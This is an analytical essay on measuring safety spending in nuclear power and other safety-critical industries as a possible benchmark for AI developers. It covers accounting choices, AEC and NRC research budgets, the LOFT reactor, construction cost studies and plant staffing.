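# How Much Safety-Critical Industries Spend on Safety, and Whether It Is a Benchmark for AI Developers

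## What counts as safety spending and how it is measured

Safety-critical industries are those in which a failure can kill people or do damage on a large scale. The usual examples are nuclear power, aviation, drug development, oil refining and spaceflight. Banking is often included because a bank's failure can ruin people who never dealt with it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use these industries as a benchmark for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI's risk rules with those of nuclear energy, aviation, pharmaceuticals and food. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* draws a parallel between AI developers and drug developers, and some researchers have called on AI developers to spend a third of their research and development (R&D) budgets on safety. Almost no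 company in the older industries reports safety spending as a separate item, so anyone who wants to know what share they spend has to construct the figure, and the result depends heavily on the method.

AI companies' accounts are no more helpful for measuring safety spending. The research group Epoch AI split the costs of three developers for all or part of 2025 (Anthropic in the United States, MiniMax and Z.ai in China) into R&D computing, other computing, staff and a remainder. Safety work is spread across all of these categories. A safety researcher's salary counts as staff, while their experiments count as R&D computing, along with the training runs for the next product.

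### Three counts of the same spending

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe if its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft faces different standards on a passenger route and in military service.

Compliance is the work a company does to meet legal and regulatory requirements and to show that it meets them. Assurance is work that produces evidence that a product or plant is safe enough, as opposed to work that makes it safer. For example, thickening a reactor wall makes a plant safer, while X-raying the wall's welds provides assurance, and is also compliance if the law requires it. Assurance can also lead to safety improvements, as when an inspector finds a bad weld and has it repaired. Much assurance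 is verification and validation (V&V), in which engineers check that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the real need. In many industries, the developer then assembles the evidence into a "safety case", a documented argument that the safeguards will work in the conditions the designers expected.

A safety share is spending (or staff) on safety divided by a stated total. Analysts can draw the line round "safety" in three places:

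- The **narrow count** takes only dedicated safety and compliance staff and their budgets.
- The **assurance count** adds testing, inspection, quality assurance and certification.
- The **full count** also adds design features that exist mainly for safety, such as backup systems and containment.

Suppose a hypothetical nuclear plant builder has costs of $1,000 million. It spends $20 million on its safety department, $130 million on testing, quality assurance and certification, and $250 million on backup systems and containment. Its safety share is 2% on the narrow count, 15% on the assurance count and 40% on the full count. Comparing an AI developer's spending on its safety team with the 40% would be misleading, because the 40% also includes assurance work, backup systems and containment.

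A wider count of safety spending requires more judgement. A payroll shows who works in the safety department, but not whether a tester who catches a crash is working on safety or on a product that customers will want to buy. Design features are even harder to classify. A containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, keeps radioactive material in during an accident, but it also supports the reactor's steam supply system. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) reviewed patents and journal papers for *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* and found that Westinghouse's aims in redesigning the containment for its AP1000 reactor included simplicity and ease of construction as well as safety. An analyst therefore has to decide what fraction of the new structure's cost belongs in the full count.

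The share spent on safety also varies within an industry, because riskier components need more safety measures. Engineers grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. According to the National Academies, a traffic light might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4, and each step up typically brings more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter design limits. An industry's average therefore depends on the mix of things it builds.

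### The total underneath

The choice of denominator can change the figure as much as the choice of what is counted as safety spending. Suppose the builder's $1,000 million is made up of $200 million for R&D and design and $800 million of capital cost, and it sells the plant for $1,250 million. Of its 2,000 employees, 60 work in the safety department and another 400 in testing, inspection and certification.

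| Divided by | Narrow count | Assurance count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs ($1,000 million) | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| Revenue ($1,250 million) | 1.6% | 12% | 32% |
| Capital cost ($800 million) | 2.5% | 19% | 50% |
| R&D ($200 million) | 10% | 75% | 200% |
| Headcount (2,000) | 3% | 23% | no figure |

The 200% is in a sense a mistake, because it counts backup pumps and containment, which were never part of the R&D budget. A share makes sense only when the total includes the spending being measured. The other cell is blank because the full count includes physical structures such as concrete walls, which a headcount cannot measure.

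Operating costs are counted separately from construction costs. Once the plant is running, its owner might spend $100 million a year to operate it, including $12 million for safety staff and inspections. That 12% and the builder's 15% cover different companies and different years, so their average would not describe either company's spending.

The choice of denominator also changes the percentage in real accounts. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion and its revenue was $4.5 billion. Computing accounted for $6.8 billion of the expenses, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. A hypothetical $100 million of safety spending would be 1.0% of expenses, 2.2% of revenue or 3.4% of expenses excluding computing.

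### What the company would have done anyway

Governments often estimate the cost of their rules, but these estimates measure the burden a rule adds, not everything an industry spends on safety. The Australian Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2024) gives the example of a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence. If airports normally put up fences for their own reasons, the rule may add no burden, and the estimate then excludes the cost of the fence.

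Draft guidance from the OECD (2014), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, follows the same principle. In its example, 1,000 firms that file quarterly reports must start filing monthly, at $200 a report. The firms will spend $2.4 million a year on reporting, but the OECD counts only the $1.6 million for the eight extra reports each firm files a year. For new equipment, the OECD asks for both the gross cost and a net cost that allows for machinery the firm would soon have replaced anyway.

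A safety share of total spending includes measures a company would take without being required to, such as putting up a fence, while a compliance estimate leaves them out. The two measures differ most for careful firms. A company that already exceeded every rule would have a high safety share and a compliance cost near zero. Özcan found that risk management in AI rested mainly on the companies' own governance, so a compliance estimate would leave out most of what a developer spends voluntarily.

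### A share of the cost or a share of the increase

Much research on nuclear construction explains why costs rose rather than what they consist of. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard American reactor between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, administration and site services but not materials, equipment or installation labour. Indirect costs' share of the plant's total cost may be different, and much indirect spending has nothing to do with safety.

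They also attributed roughly 30% of the rise in containment building costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety personnel, including government regulators, whose presence on site interfered with construction. If a structure's cost rose from $100 million to $200 million, 30% of the increase would be $30 million, or 15% of the new cost. The share would be somewhat higher for containment buildings, because their cost more than doubled. The original $100 million may also have included safety spending, which the 30% does not measure. The direct cost of the containment was only 3–4% of the cost of a whole plant in 1976 and 1987, so the finding does not mean that safety rules account for 30% of the cost of nuclear power.

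### The cost of quality

Quality management, the discipline of making products without defects, has its own way of sorting such costs. In the 1950s the American engineers Joseph Juran and Armand Feigenbaum urged managers to add up what poor quality cost them, and Feigenbaum sorted the money into prevention, appraisal and failure. Later users split failure in two:

- Prevention covers training, design reviews and control of the production process.
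- Appraisal covers inspection, testing and audits.
- Internal failure covers scrap and rework before the product leaves the factory.
- External failure covers what happens afterwards, such as recalls, warranty claims and lawsuits.

The total cost of quality is the sum of prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure costs, and a firm that saves on prevention can easily end up with a higher total. Fewer design reviews mean more defects, which require more inspection, and the defects that inspectors miss surface late. The National Academies note that errors engineers find late in design cost far more to fix than errors they find while writing the requirements. In a hypothetical example, firm A spends $1 million on prevention, $9 million on appraisal, $8 million on internal failures and $12 million on external failures, for a total of $30 million. Firm B spends $4 million on each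 of the first three and $3 million on external failures, for a total of $15 million.

Counting prevention and appraisal as safety spending gives $10 million for firm A and $8 million for firm B, so firm A appears to care more about safety even though it is the worse firm. High spending on assurance can be a sign of weak prevention. Quality Magazine reports that quality programmes of the 1950s relied on heavy sampling of incoming parts, which cost far more and worked less well than statistical control of the process at the supplier.

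The evidence for the model is decent but not strong. *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* reports that companies which adopted such methods cut their quality costs, though most quality programmes do not use them. Companies that tried and failed have less reason to publish. *Modelling quality‐cost dynamics* (1996) records complaints that the models were imprecise and had too little theory behind them. The model is even harder to apply to safety. A factory finds defects every day and can track the fall in its failure costs, but a refinery may go decades without an explosion and record no external failure costs, whether it was careful or lucky. When an explosion does happen, much of the cost falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts.

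### Where the figures come from

Budget records are the most reliable evidence of how much is spent. Governments compile them to request money from legislatures and later account for it, so the amounts are usually right. The categories are less reliable, because an agency can label a programme "safety" when safety is popular and something else when it is not. Public budgets also exclude what companies spend from their own funds.

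Engineers draw up cost accounts to estimate the price of the next plant, so an analyst who wants to measure safety spending has to reassign the costs afterwards. Eash-Gates and colleagues used 61 accounts from a US Department of Energy database and divided the indirect costs among the plant's components by formula. If a building used 5% of the site labour, they assigned it 5% of the labour-related indirect costs. They did the same for indirect costs related to materials, factory equipment and safety-related components. They call the results rough estimates, and a different formula would have divided the costs differently.

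Project cost studies, which are common for medicines, add up what one product cost from the start of development to approval. The data often come from the drug companies, which benefit from a high figure because it helps them justify prices and argue against new requirements. Researchers must also decide how much of the cost of failed projects to assign to successful ones.

Software engineers can measure effort instead of spending by logging the hours they spend on each activity. Logged hours measure the work more directly than invoices do. But few companies publish them, and those that do may be better organised than the rest. Firms that sell testing tools also have a reason to circulate the most alarming numbers.

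Surveys of compliance costs have a similar weakness. A trade association that dislikes a rule may well fund the survey, and the managers with the largest grievances are the most likely to respond. Even honest answers may not be comparable, because firms differ so much in what they count as overheads. For this reason, the OECD prefers a flat benchmark in many cases. One Australian manual adds 50% to direct wage costs. Payroll data don't depend on opinion, but they do depend on job titles, so they miss contractors and engineers who spend two days a week on safety. In *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026) tried to avoid relying on job titles by basing their estimates on the tasks workers perform.

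Outsiders seldom have access to AI developers' budgets or payrolls, so they use substitutes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications: 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, which a language model classified by title. By this measure, Anthropic's safety share fell steadily. The author acknowledges that the company's product side may simply have started to publish more, and that a blog post at one company is not equivalent to a paper at another. Publication counts also do not show how much each company spends on safety.

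Accident investigators often have legal powers that survey teams lack to obtain internal memos and take testimony, so they can show who cut which budget and what warnings reached managers. But they don't investigate companies that made the same cut and had no accident, so they have no basis for comparison, and hindsight can make an ordinary saving look like an obvious mistake.

Economic theory can identify when a firm will spend too little on safety, given assumptions about what the firm knows and stands to lose, but seldom by how much. Statistical tests can estimate the size of such relationships across many firms or places, but they show only associations and cover only recorded data. Andrews and colleagues, for example, link the rise in American regulatory costs since 2012 to a 0.5% decline in labour productivity. They measure productivity as output per worker, which does not account for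 any accidents that rules prevented.

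## Public budgets for reactor safety research since the 1950s

Budget records show how much the US government spent on reactor safety research when nuclear power was new. The industry at that stage resembles AI today more closely than a mature industry does. The records cover experiments and calculations about how reactors fail, but not the cost of building safer plants.

### One agency with two jobs

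Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to make nuclear weapons. In 1954 it also told the AEC to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not reconcile these duties, and that the AEC gradually lost the public's confidence in its safety programmes by putting weapons and promotion first. Some officials saw regulation as a threat to nuclear power, which Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

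The same conflict affected research funding. The AEC's regulatory staff decided whether proposed plants were safe enough to license, but the Division of Reactor Development, whose main job was developing new reactors, ran the safety experiments. The regulators had no research budget of their own, according to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, so much of what they needed to know about accidents went unstudied.

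*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes hundreds of small experiments from the early 1950s onwards, including a series in which researchers deliberately destroyed reactor cores. These experiments offered little guidance on the accident that most worried engineers in the 1960s, a loss of coolant. America's commercial plants were mostly light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe bursts and the water escapes, the fuel can melt, because it keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops. An emergency core cooling system is meant to flood the core before that happens. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core might breach the containment building. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real reactor accident.

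### What the AEC spent

Walker puts the AEC's safety research at about $24 million in fiscal 1963 and an estimated $35.4 million in fiscal 1966. Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983) puts the agency's total spending in fiscal 1966 at $2,403 million, so safety research was about 1.5% of the total. But that total includes nuclear weapons, so it is a poor base for calculating the safety share of civilian reactor spending.

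Spending on light-water safety research then fell, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were ordering dozens of light-water plants. The Vietnam War and new social programmes had strained the federal budget, and the Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that it had issued permits to build, not to operate, and that many safety questions were still open. The bureau did not insist on a cut, but it refused the large increases the AEC wanted.

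Inside the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), research on light-water reactor safety had to compete with work on the breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The AEC (1971) reported that breeders cooled by liquid metal had the "highest priority" in its reactor work. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, thought industry could by then look after water-cooled reactors.

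The federal government spent $682 million on the breeder programme from 1969 to 1972, or about $170 million a year, according to official figures in Cochran's account of the programme. That is more than seven times the $23 million spent annually on light-water safety research. Breeder safety research received $7 million in fiscal 1970, about 4% of the programme's yearly average. Together, breeder and light-water safety research came to $30 million, or roughly 15% of combined spending on the breeder and light-water safety. The AEC was also developing reactors for ships and spacecraft, and including them would probably lower the share.

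### The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor

The AEC planned to settle the main questions about coolant loss with a purpose-built reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). LOFT would produce 50 megawatts of heat, a small fraction of a commercial reactor's output, and would have its own containment building. In the original plan of 1963, the programme ended with engineers draining the cooling water and letting the core melt. In 1967 the AEC changed the aim to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown. The date of the main nuclear tests kept slipping:

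| Date of forecast | Main nuclear tests expected |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | By winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May 1971 to September 1972 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |

The first nuclear test of a large pipe break finally took place in December 1978, according to *Seventies*, an unsigned history of reactor safety.

Walker doubts that money was the main cause of the delay. The change of aim in 1967 meant redesigning the reactor, which nearly halted construction for two years. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, failed to recruit the engineers it needed. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, which slowed the safety research. He had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, and the Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes him as sharing Rickover's faith in quality control and backup systems. Phillips objected that such standards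 made little sense for a reactor whose purpose was to have an accident.

Some people in Idaho thought that Shaw was diverting money from LOFT to pay for breeders. *Seventies* also recounts allegations in the magazine *Science* that his division had "bootlegged" money from water-reactor safety and forbidden safety researchers to contact the regulators directly. According to Walker's account, which draws on the AEC's own records, Shaw cut light-water safety research to pay for breeder safety, and the commissioners supported him. LOFT's allocation rose gradually, but inflation and the quality standards also raised its costs. The cuts most clearly harmed other light-water experiments, several of which stopped.

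In November 1969, the AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, complained in *Reactor Safety Research*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, that funding for the next two years would fall well below the AEC's own estimate of what it needed. Research on core melting, earthquakes and other hazards had slowed, stopped or never begun, and LOFT would take a "very substantial proportion of the limited funds."

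The advisers disagreed about whether LOFT was worthwhile. It would run an accident from start to finish in a working reactor and might reveal something unexpected, but nobody had identified a licensing decision that its results would settle. The contractor's own staff said that the greatest uncertainty was how emergency water would spread through the core before flooding it, and that LOFT was badly suited to studying this. Most of the committee thought the AEC should not go ahead with LOFT if it crowded out other urgent research. Spending more on LOFT could therefore have reduced the amount of useful safety research, even if the total budget stayed the same.

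### The water that missed the core

A year later, in November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran much smaller experiments. They heated a model core with electricity, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Unexpectedly, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and its single cooling loop gave water fewer routes to the core than the two to four loops in commercial plants. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting how emergency cooling would perform had missed something important, but not that the cooling would fail in a real plant.

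The researchers reported the result in February 1971, and the AEC tried to keep it quiet until the press learned of it in May. By then budget cuts had left the agency poorly equipped to investigate. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Engineers had dismantled the test model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. The AEC's chairman appealed to the White House budget office and got $2 million. One of his senior managers thought the agency needed another $30–40 million, which was more than it had been spending on light-water safety research each year.

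In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for its task force to finish. The rules capped the temperature of the fuel's metal casing at 2,300°F during an accident, which forced some plants to run at slightly lower power. Critics, including some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories, doubted that the rules were strict enough. The agency then held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. According to *Seventies*, the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages, and the final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways.

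In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took light-water safety research away from Shaw's division and pushed for much more money. In October 1974 Congress and President Ford split the AEC into a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation, and a separate energy research agency, which took over development. *Seventies* treats the breakup as the last consequence of the cooling dispute, while Walker and Wellock trace the loss of confidence in the AEC to the incompatible duties it was given in 1954.

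### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget

The NRC spent $52 million on research in fiscal 1975, $209 million in 1981 and about $108 million in 1986, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. The same document gives the budgets of the utilities' research institute in both current and 1985 dollars. Applying that adjustment to the NRC's budget gives about $98 million for 1975 and about $255 million for 1981, in 1985 dollars. In real terms, the budget grew about 2.6-fold between those years rather than fourfold, and by 1986 it was back near its 1975 level.

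The National Academies attribute the rise to the 1981 peak largely to LOFT, the most expensive part of the NRC's programme. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 mainly changed the subject of the research, which moved from large pipe breaks to more complex accidents. The later cuts fell heavily on LOFT and similar experiments, while research on estimating risks doubled. The National Academies' series ends in 1986, so it can't be used to estimate the NRC's research budget in 2026.

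### How much of nuclear research was safety research in 1986

The NRC was one of three large sponsors of civilian nuclear research. The others were the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund. Together they spent about $356 million, using fiscal 1986 figures for the two government bodies and 1985 figures for EPRI. The National Academies describe the NRC's programme as safety research and put safety at about a third of EPRI's nuclear spending. They do not calculate an overall share, but their figures allow one (in millions of dollars, rounded):

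| Sponsor | All research | Safety, without Energy Department | Safety, with Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 108.9 | 108.9 | 108.9 |
| EPRI | 65.5 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Energy Department | 181.7 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 356.2 | 130.7 | 180.7 |
| Safety share | | 37% | 51% |

The Energy Department labelled about $50 million "light-water reactor safety", but about $39 million of it paid for decommissioning LOFT and for removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island. If only the remaining $11 million counts as safety research, the share is 40%.

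The 37% depends just as much on its denominator, which reflects one definition of civilian nuclear R&D. At least 70% of the Energy Department's $182 million went to advanced reactors. The department also ran separate programmes for uranium enrichment, naval reactors and nuclear waste, each larger than the NRC's research programme. Adding all three to the total, without counting any of their work as safety research, would reduce the share to below 20%.

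The 37% also leaves out the reactor manufacturers' own research. In the 1960s they paid for studies of emergency cooling, containment and control rods, but Walker doesn't say how much they spent. They resisted paying for more, arguing that their designs were already safe and that the AEC should pay to answer questions it had raised. In 1986 the National Academies could estimate only that manufacturers' safety research was probably in the "tens of millions of dollars", because the companies kept the data confidential. If manufacturers spent a hypothetical $200 million on research, including $50 million on safety, counting it would lower the 37% to about 32%.

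Budgets also do not show whether the money produced useful knowledge. LOFT eventually produced some. It had run 43 tests by the end of 1982, and *Seventies* reports that they showed how cautious the accident calculations required after the hearings had been. But regulators had first needed that reassurance more than a decade earlier. Much of the money also went to studying the sudden rupture of a large pipe, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak and operators who misread what was happening.

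Seven years after that accident, the NRC still budgeted almost nothing for research on human error. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* took this as a sign of serious problems in how the agency set priorities. The NRC's long-range plans mostly described existing projects, fewer and fewer of its senior research staff had done research themselves, and its regulators took little interest in the results. The National Academies committee did not know how much the country should spend on nuclear safety research and saw little basis for choosing a figure until the NRC fixed its management.

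## Cost accounts from building and running nuclear power plants

Research is a small part of what the nuclear industry spends on safety. Most of the money goes into building and running plants. Engineers record it by component and activity, such as the turbine, the cooling towers or the site supervisors' wages.

### What the construction accounts measure

Eash-Gates and colleagues first examined the overnight cost of 107 American plants, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and so accrued no interest. Cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. Under industry guidelines, cost is expected to fall by about 6% per doubling once builders have experience with a design. An average over many designs could have hidden such savings, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built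 in large numbers. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

They then took one Westinghouse design and compared its 61 cost accounts in 1976 and 1987. For each account they calculated:

*share of the rise = (account's cost in 1987 − account's cost in 1976) ÷ (plant's cost in 1987 − plant's cost in 1976)*

Eash-Gates and colleagues got their figure of 72% by adding up the results for the indirect accounts. The main increases were in head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The modelled reactor was the same in both years, so a more elaborate reactor cannot explain the rise. In 1988 the government database that supplied the accounts listed a mixture of causes, including new safety rules, owners' reactions to those rules, work that crews had to redo, rigid quality assurance and low morale. Eash-Gates and colleagues found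 little quantitative evidence for any of the usual explanations.

The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) includes a 1980 government breakdown in which indirect costs were only about a third of a plant's total cost.

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a separate model of the containment building. In simplified form, it adds up the following for steel, reinforcing bar and concrete, and divides by the plant's electrical output:

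*cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)*

If a crew installs half as much concrete an hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles. Between 1976 and 1987, the building's design stayed the same, but crews installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour of work. This was the main reason the building became more expensive.

The design changed after 1987. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses natural air flow to cool the containment in an emergency, which requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it. Each layer therefore has to support itself, and the steel became five times thicker. The thicker shell accounted for 70% of the cost increase after 1987. About 80% of the total increase from 1976 to 2017 occurred after 1987.

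Finally, the researchers assigned these changes to human causes. They attributed the redesign to research and development. They divided the early fall in productivity between new quality standards, interference by safety staff on site, and generally worse site work, caused by things such as missing tools and poor morale. Research and development accounted for roughly 30% of the rise and problems on site for roughly 70%, including the 30% for safety interference. The researchers had no timings of how long inspectors held up the work, so they based this division on engineering judgement, which they checked against patents, journal papers and a survey of workers.

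Suppose the containment is 4% of a plant's cost, the top of the range for 1976 and 1987, and that its cost has doubled. Safety interference would then account for 30% of half of that 4%, or about 0.6% of the plant's cost. This figure leaves out interference elsewhere on the site, and the containment is itself largely a safety feature, so 0.6% is not safety's full share of the plant's cost. The Institute for Progress cites the study as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988, but this applies a figure for one building over four decades to whole plants over twelve years.

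### Changing rules or poor management

The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed the regulators in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1990 chapter that a blog reposted in 2012. One of the two effects he described was "regulatory ratcheting", meaning that the rules tightened and never loosened. According to a study he cites, new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, concrete by 27%, piping by 50% and electrical cable by 36%.

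He called the other effect "regulatory turbulence", meaning rules that changed while a plant was being built. Some crews had to chip out concrete they had already poured. A supervisor who found a pipe in the way of a valve had to ask the engineers at head office, who reran their vibration and earthquake calculations while the welders waited. On an ordinary site, he would have just moved it a few inches.

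Cohen's best evidence is a comparison from the same government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used. It gives the labour cost of the median nuclear plant, of a small group of nuclear plants with the lowest costs, and of a coal plant (in 1987 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, rounded):

| Type of labour | Median nuclear | Best-built nuclear | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft workers | 440 | 240 | 310 |
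| Engineering | 410 | 170 | 60 |
| Site supervision | 320 | 70 | 50 |
| Other professionals | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Construction services, insurance and taxes | 290 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | 1,520 | 660 | 520 |

The best-built plants used much the same materials as the median ones, bought from the same suppliers at the same prices. Cohen's percentages imply that materials cost about $680 per kilowatt, and that the median plant cost about $2,200 per kilowatt in total and the best-built about $1,340. The difference of $860 per kilowatt, or 39% of the median plant's cost, therefore went on extra labour.

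The growth rates support the same conclusion. Between 1976 and 1988, costs adjusted for general inflation grew by a factor of about 2.4 for the median nuclear plant, about 1.35 for the best-built nuclear plants, and about 1.25 for coal plants.

Cohen attributes the gap to turbulence, since the same new rule would have affected plants at different stages differently. His larger claim, that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, is weaker. He calculates that between 1971 and 1980 construction costs doubled after inflation and longer building times doubled the total again, and he attributes both increases entirely to regulation. Yet he concedes that ratcheting did not directly cause all of the rise in labour costs, because the best-built plants avoided that rise. Interest rates also rose sharply during the 1970s, which made each year of delay more expensive.

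In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, uses the timing of cost increases to argue that regulation made American reactors more expensive. It describes two jumps in cost rather than a steady rise. The first followed a 1971 court ruling in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing was subject to the new environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years while the Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its rules, and reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The second jump followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build.

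The second comparison has a selection problem. Badly run projects take longer, so among plants begun in 1972, the badly run ones were more likely to be finished after the Three Mile Island accident. The later group would look slow and expensive even if the rules had stayed the same. The Institute for Progress reports an estimate that the safety changes after the accident added 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to its material cost. Even if that is right, most of the 2.8-fold difference must come from other causes, such as alterations to half-built plants, delay, poor management or rules that already existed.

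The Breakthrough Institute accepts that regulation was not the only cause of high costs. American utilities could pass construction costs on to their customers, so neither they nor their suppliers had much reason to economise. It also points out that regulation is expensive mainly because it changes the design of reactors, an effect that estimates of paperwork costs miss. The newest French reactor, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs around twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor.

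Others have put more of the blame on management. When Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) why some plants had such serious defects, the NRC responded with Altman, Ankrum and Brach's *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (1984). According to the NRC's summary, the root cause of the major problems was that some utilities' managements could not or did not keep control of their projects. The study also criticised the NRC's own licensing and inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, likewise noted that some American plants had been very successful while others had been abandoned after their owners spent billions of dollars.

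Low productivity fits this reading fairly well. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress found that craft workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours because of overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours redoing work. These hours cannot be divided neatly between poor management and rule changes, because a rule change can also upset delivery schedules and send several crews into the same room. A general decline in American construction productivity does not explain the losses well, because productivity fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in the industry as a whole. Productivity was still low at the two most recent American projects, Vogtle and VC Summer, where Eash-Gates and colleagues report that crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assume.

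The available comparisons support both readings. According to Cohen, Duke Power had a reputation as one of the most efficient nuclear builders, yet its costs rose from $181 per kilowatt in 1973–74 to $1,703 in 1985–87. Consumer prices rose only about 2.6-fold over roughly the same period, so good management was evidently not enough to keep costs down. But the cost gap between the median and best-built plants existed in the same year and under the same regulator, so the written rules alone cannot explain it.

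Researchers would need records from individual plants to distinguish between these explanations. The most useful would be dated lists of design changes, with the reason for each change (a new rule, a design error, a contractor's mistake) and the hours of work it caused. They would also need to know how complete each plant was when a rule took effect. If Cohen is right, plants at the same stage should have had similar overruns whoever ran them, whereas their overruns would differ widely if management was the main cause. State regulators reviewed many utilities' construction spending before letting them charge customers for it, and their files are a likely place to find such records.

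### What regulation costs a running plant

American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) has the most widely available figures for running plants. The forum is a think tank critical of regulation, but its figures for capital spending come from industry surveys. American nuclear plants spent $629 million on regulatory capital projects in 2006 and about $2 billion in 2015. The average per plant rose from $9.6 million to $32.7 million.

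| Year | Regulatory share of capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 18.8% |
| 2010 | 24% |
| 2015 | 32% |

The later figures probably include a temporary surge in spending. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC ordered plants to add emergency pumps, better instruments for monitoring spent fuel and stronger vents. By one estimate, this cost $3.6 billion. If the plants spread that over four years, they spent $900 million a year, nearly half of their regulatory capital spending in 2015. Total capital spending also fell from $7.3 billion in 2010 to $6.3 billion in 2015, which raised the regulatory share further.

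Paperwork is much cheaper. The forum estimated that it costs $8.6 million a year per plant. That estimate is at least plausible, since one utility privately reported costs of $7.4–8.9 million a year for a plant with one reactor and $12.5–15.5 million for a plant with two.

The forum's figure for the average fees a plant pays the NRC, $22 million a year, is harder to believe. At that rate, 61 plants would have paid $1.3 billion, more than the NRC's entire budget of roughly $1 billion. Even if the plants had funded the whole agency, they would have paid an average of only about $16 million each. The forum's figure for the total regulatory burden, $60 million a year per plant, includes $20 million for fees, so it is probably several million dollars too high.

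Some of the forum's other evidence is weak too. The forum reports a correlation above 0.9 between plants' operating costs and the number of restrictions in the NRC's rules, but any two things that rise steadily over the same years will show a high correlation. It also counts $15.7 billion of "regulatory liabilities", most of it for dismantling old plants and disposing of spent fuel. One company's entry is the expense of a refuelling shutdown, an ordinary cost of running a reactor.

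The forum also expresses regulatory costs as a share of each plant's profit. It assumes a cost of $30 million at every plant, so the share varies only with profit. It is 12% at Millstone in Connecticut and 1,287% at FitzPatrick in New York, which was barely profitable.

### Who works at a nuclear plant

Staff lists give a clearer picture of the narrow count than spending does. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published median staffing for 43 kinds of work, using data from 67 reactors in North America and western Europe. Grouping them by their connection with safety gives:

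| Work | One reactor | Two reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 119 | 128 |
| Radiation protection | 29 | 42 |
| Safety review, licensing, emergency planning, fire, workplace safety and environment | 24 | 28 |
| Quality assurance and inspection | 15 | 18 |
| Training | 32 | 43 |
| Everyone else | 513 | 753 |
| Total | 732 | 1,012 |

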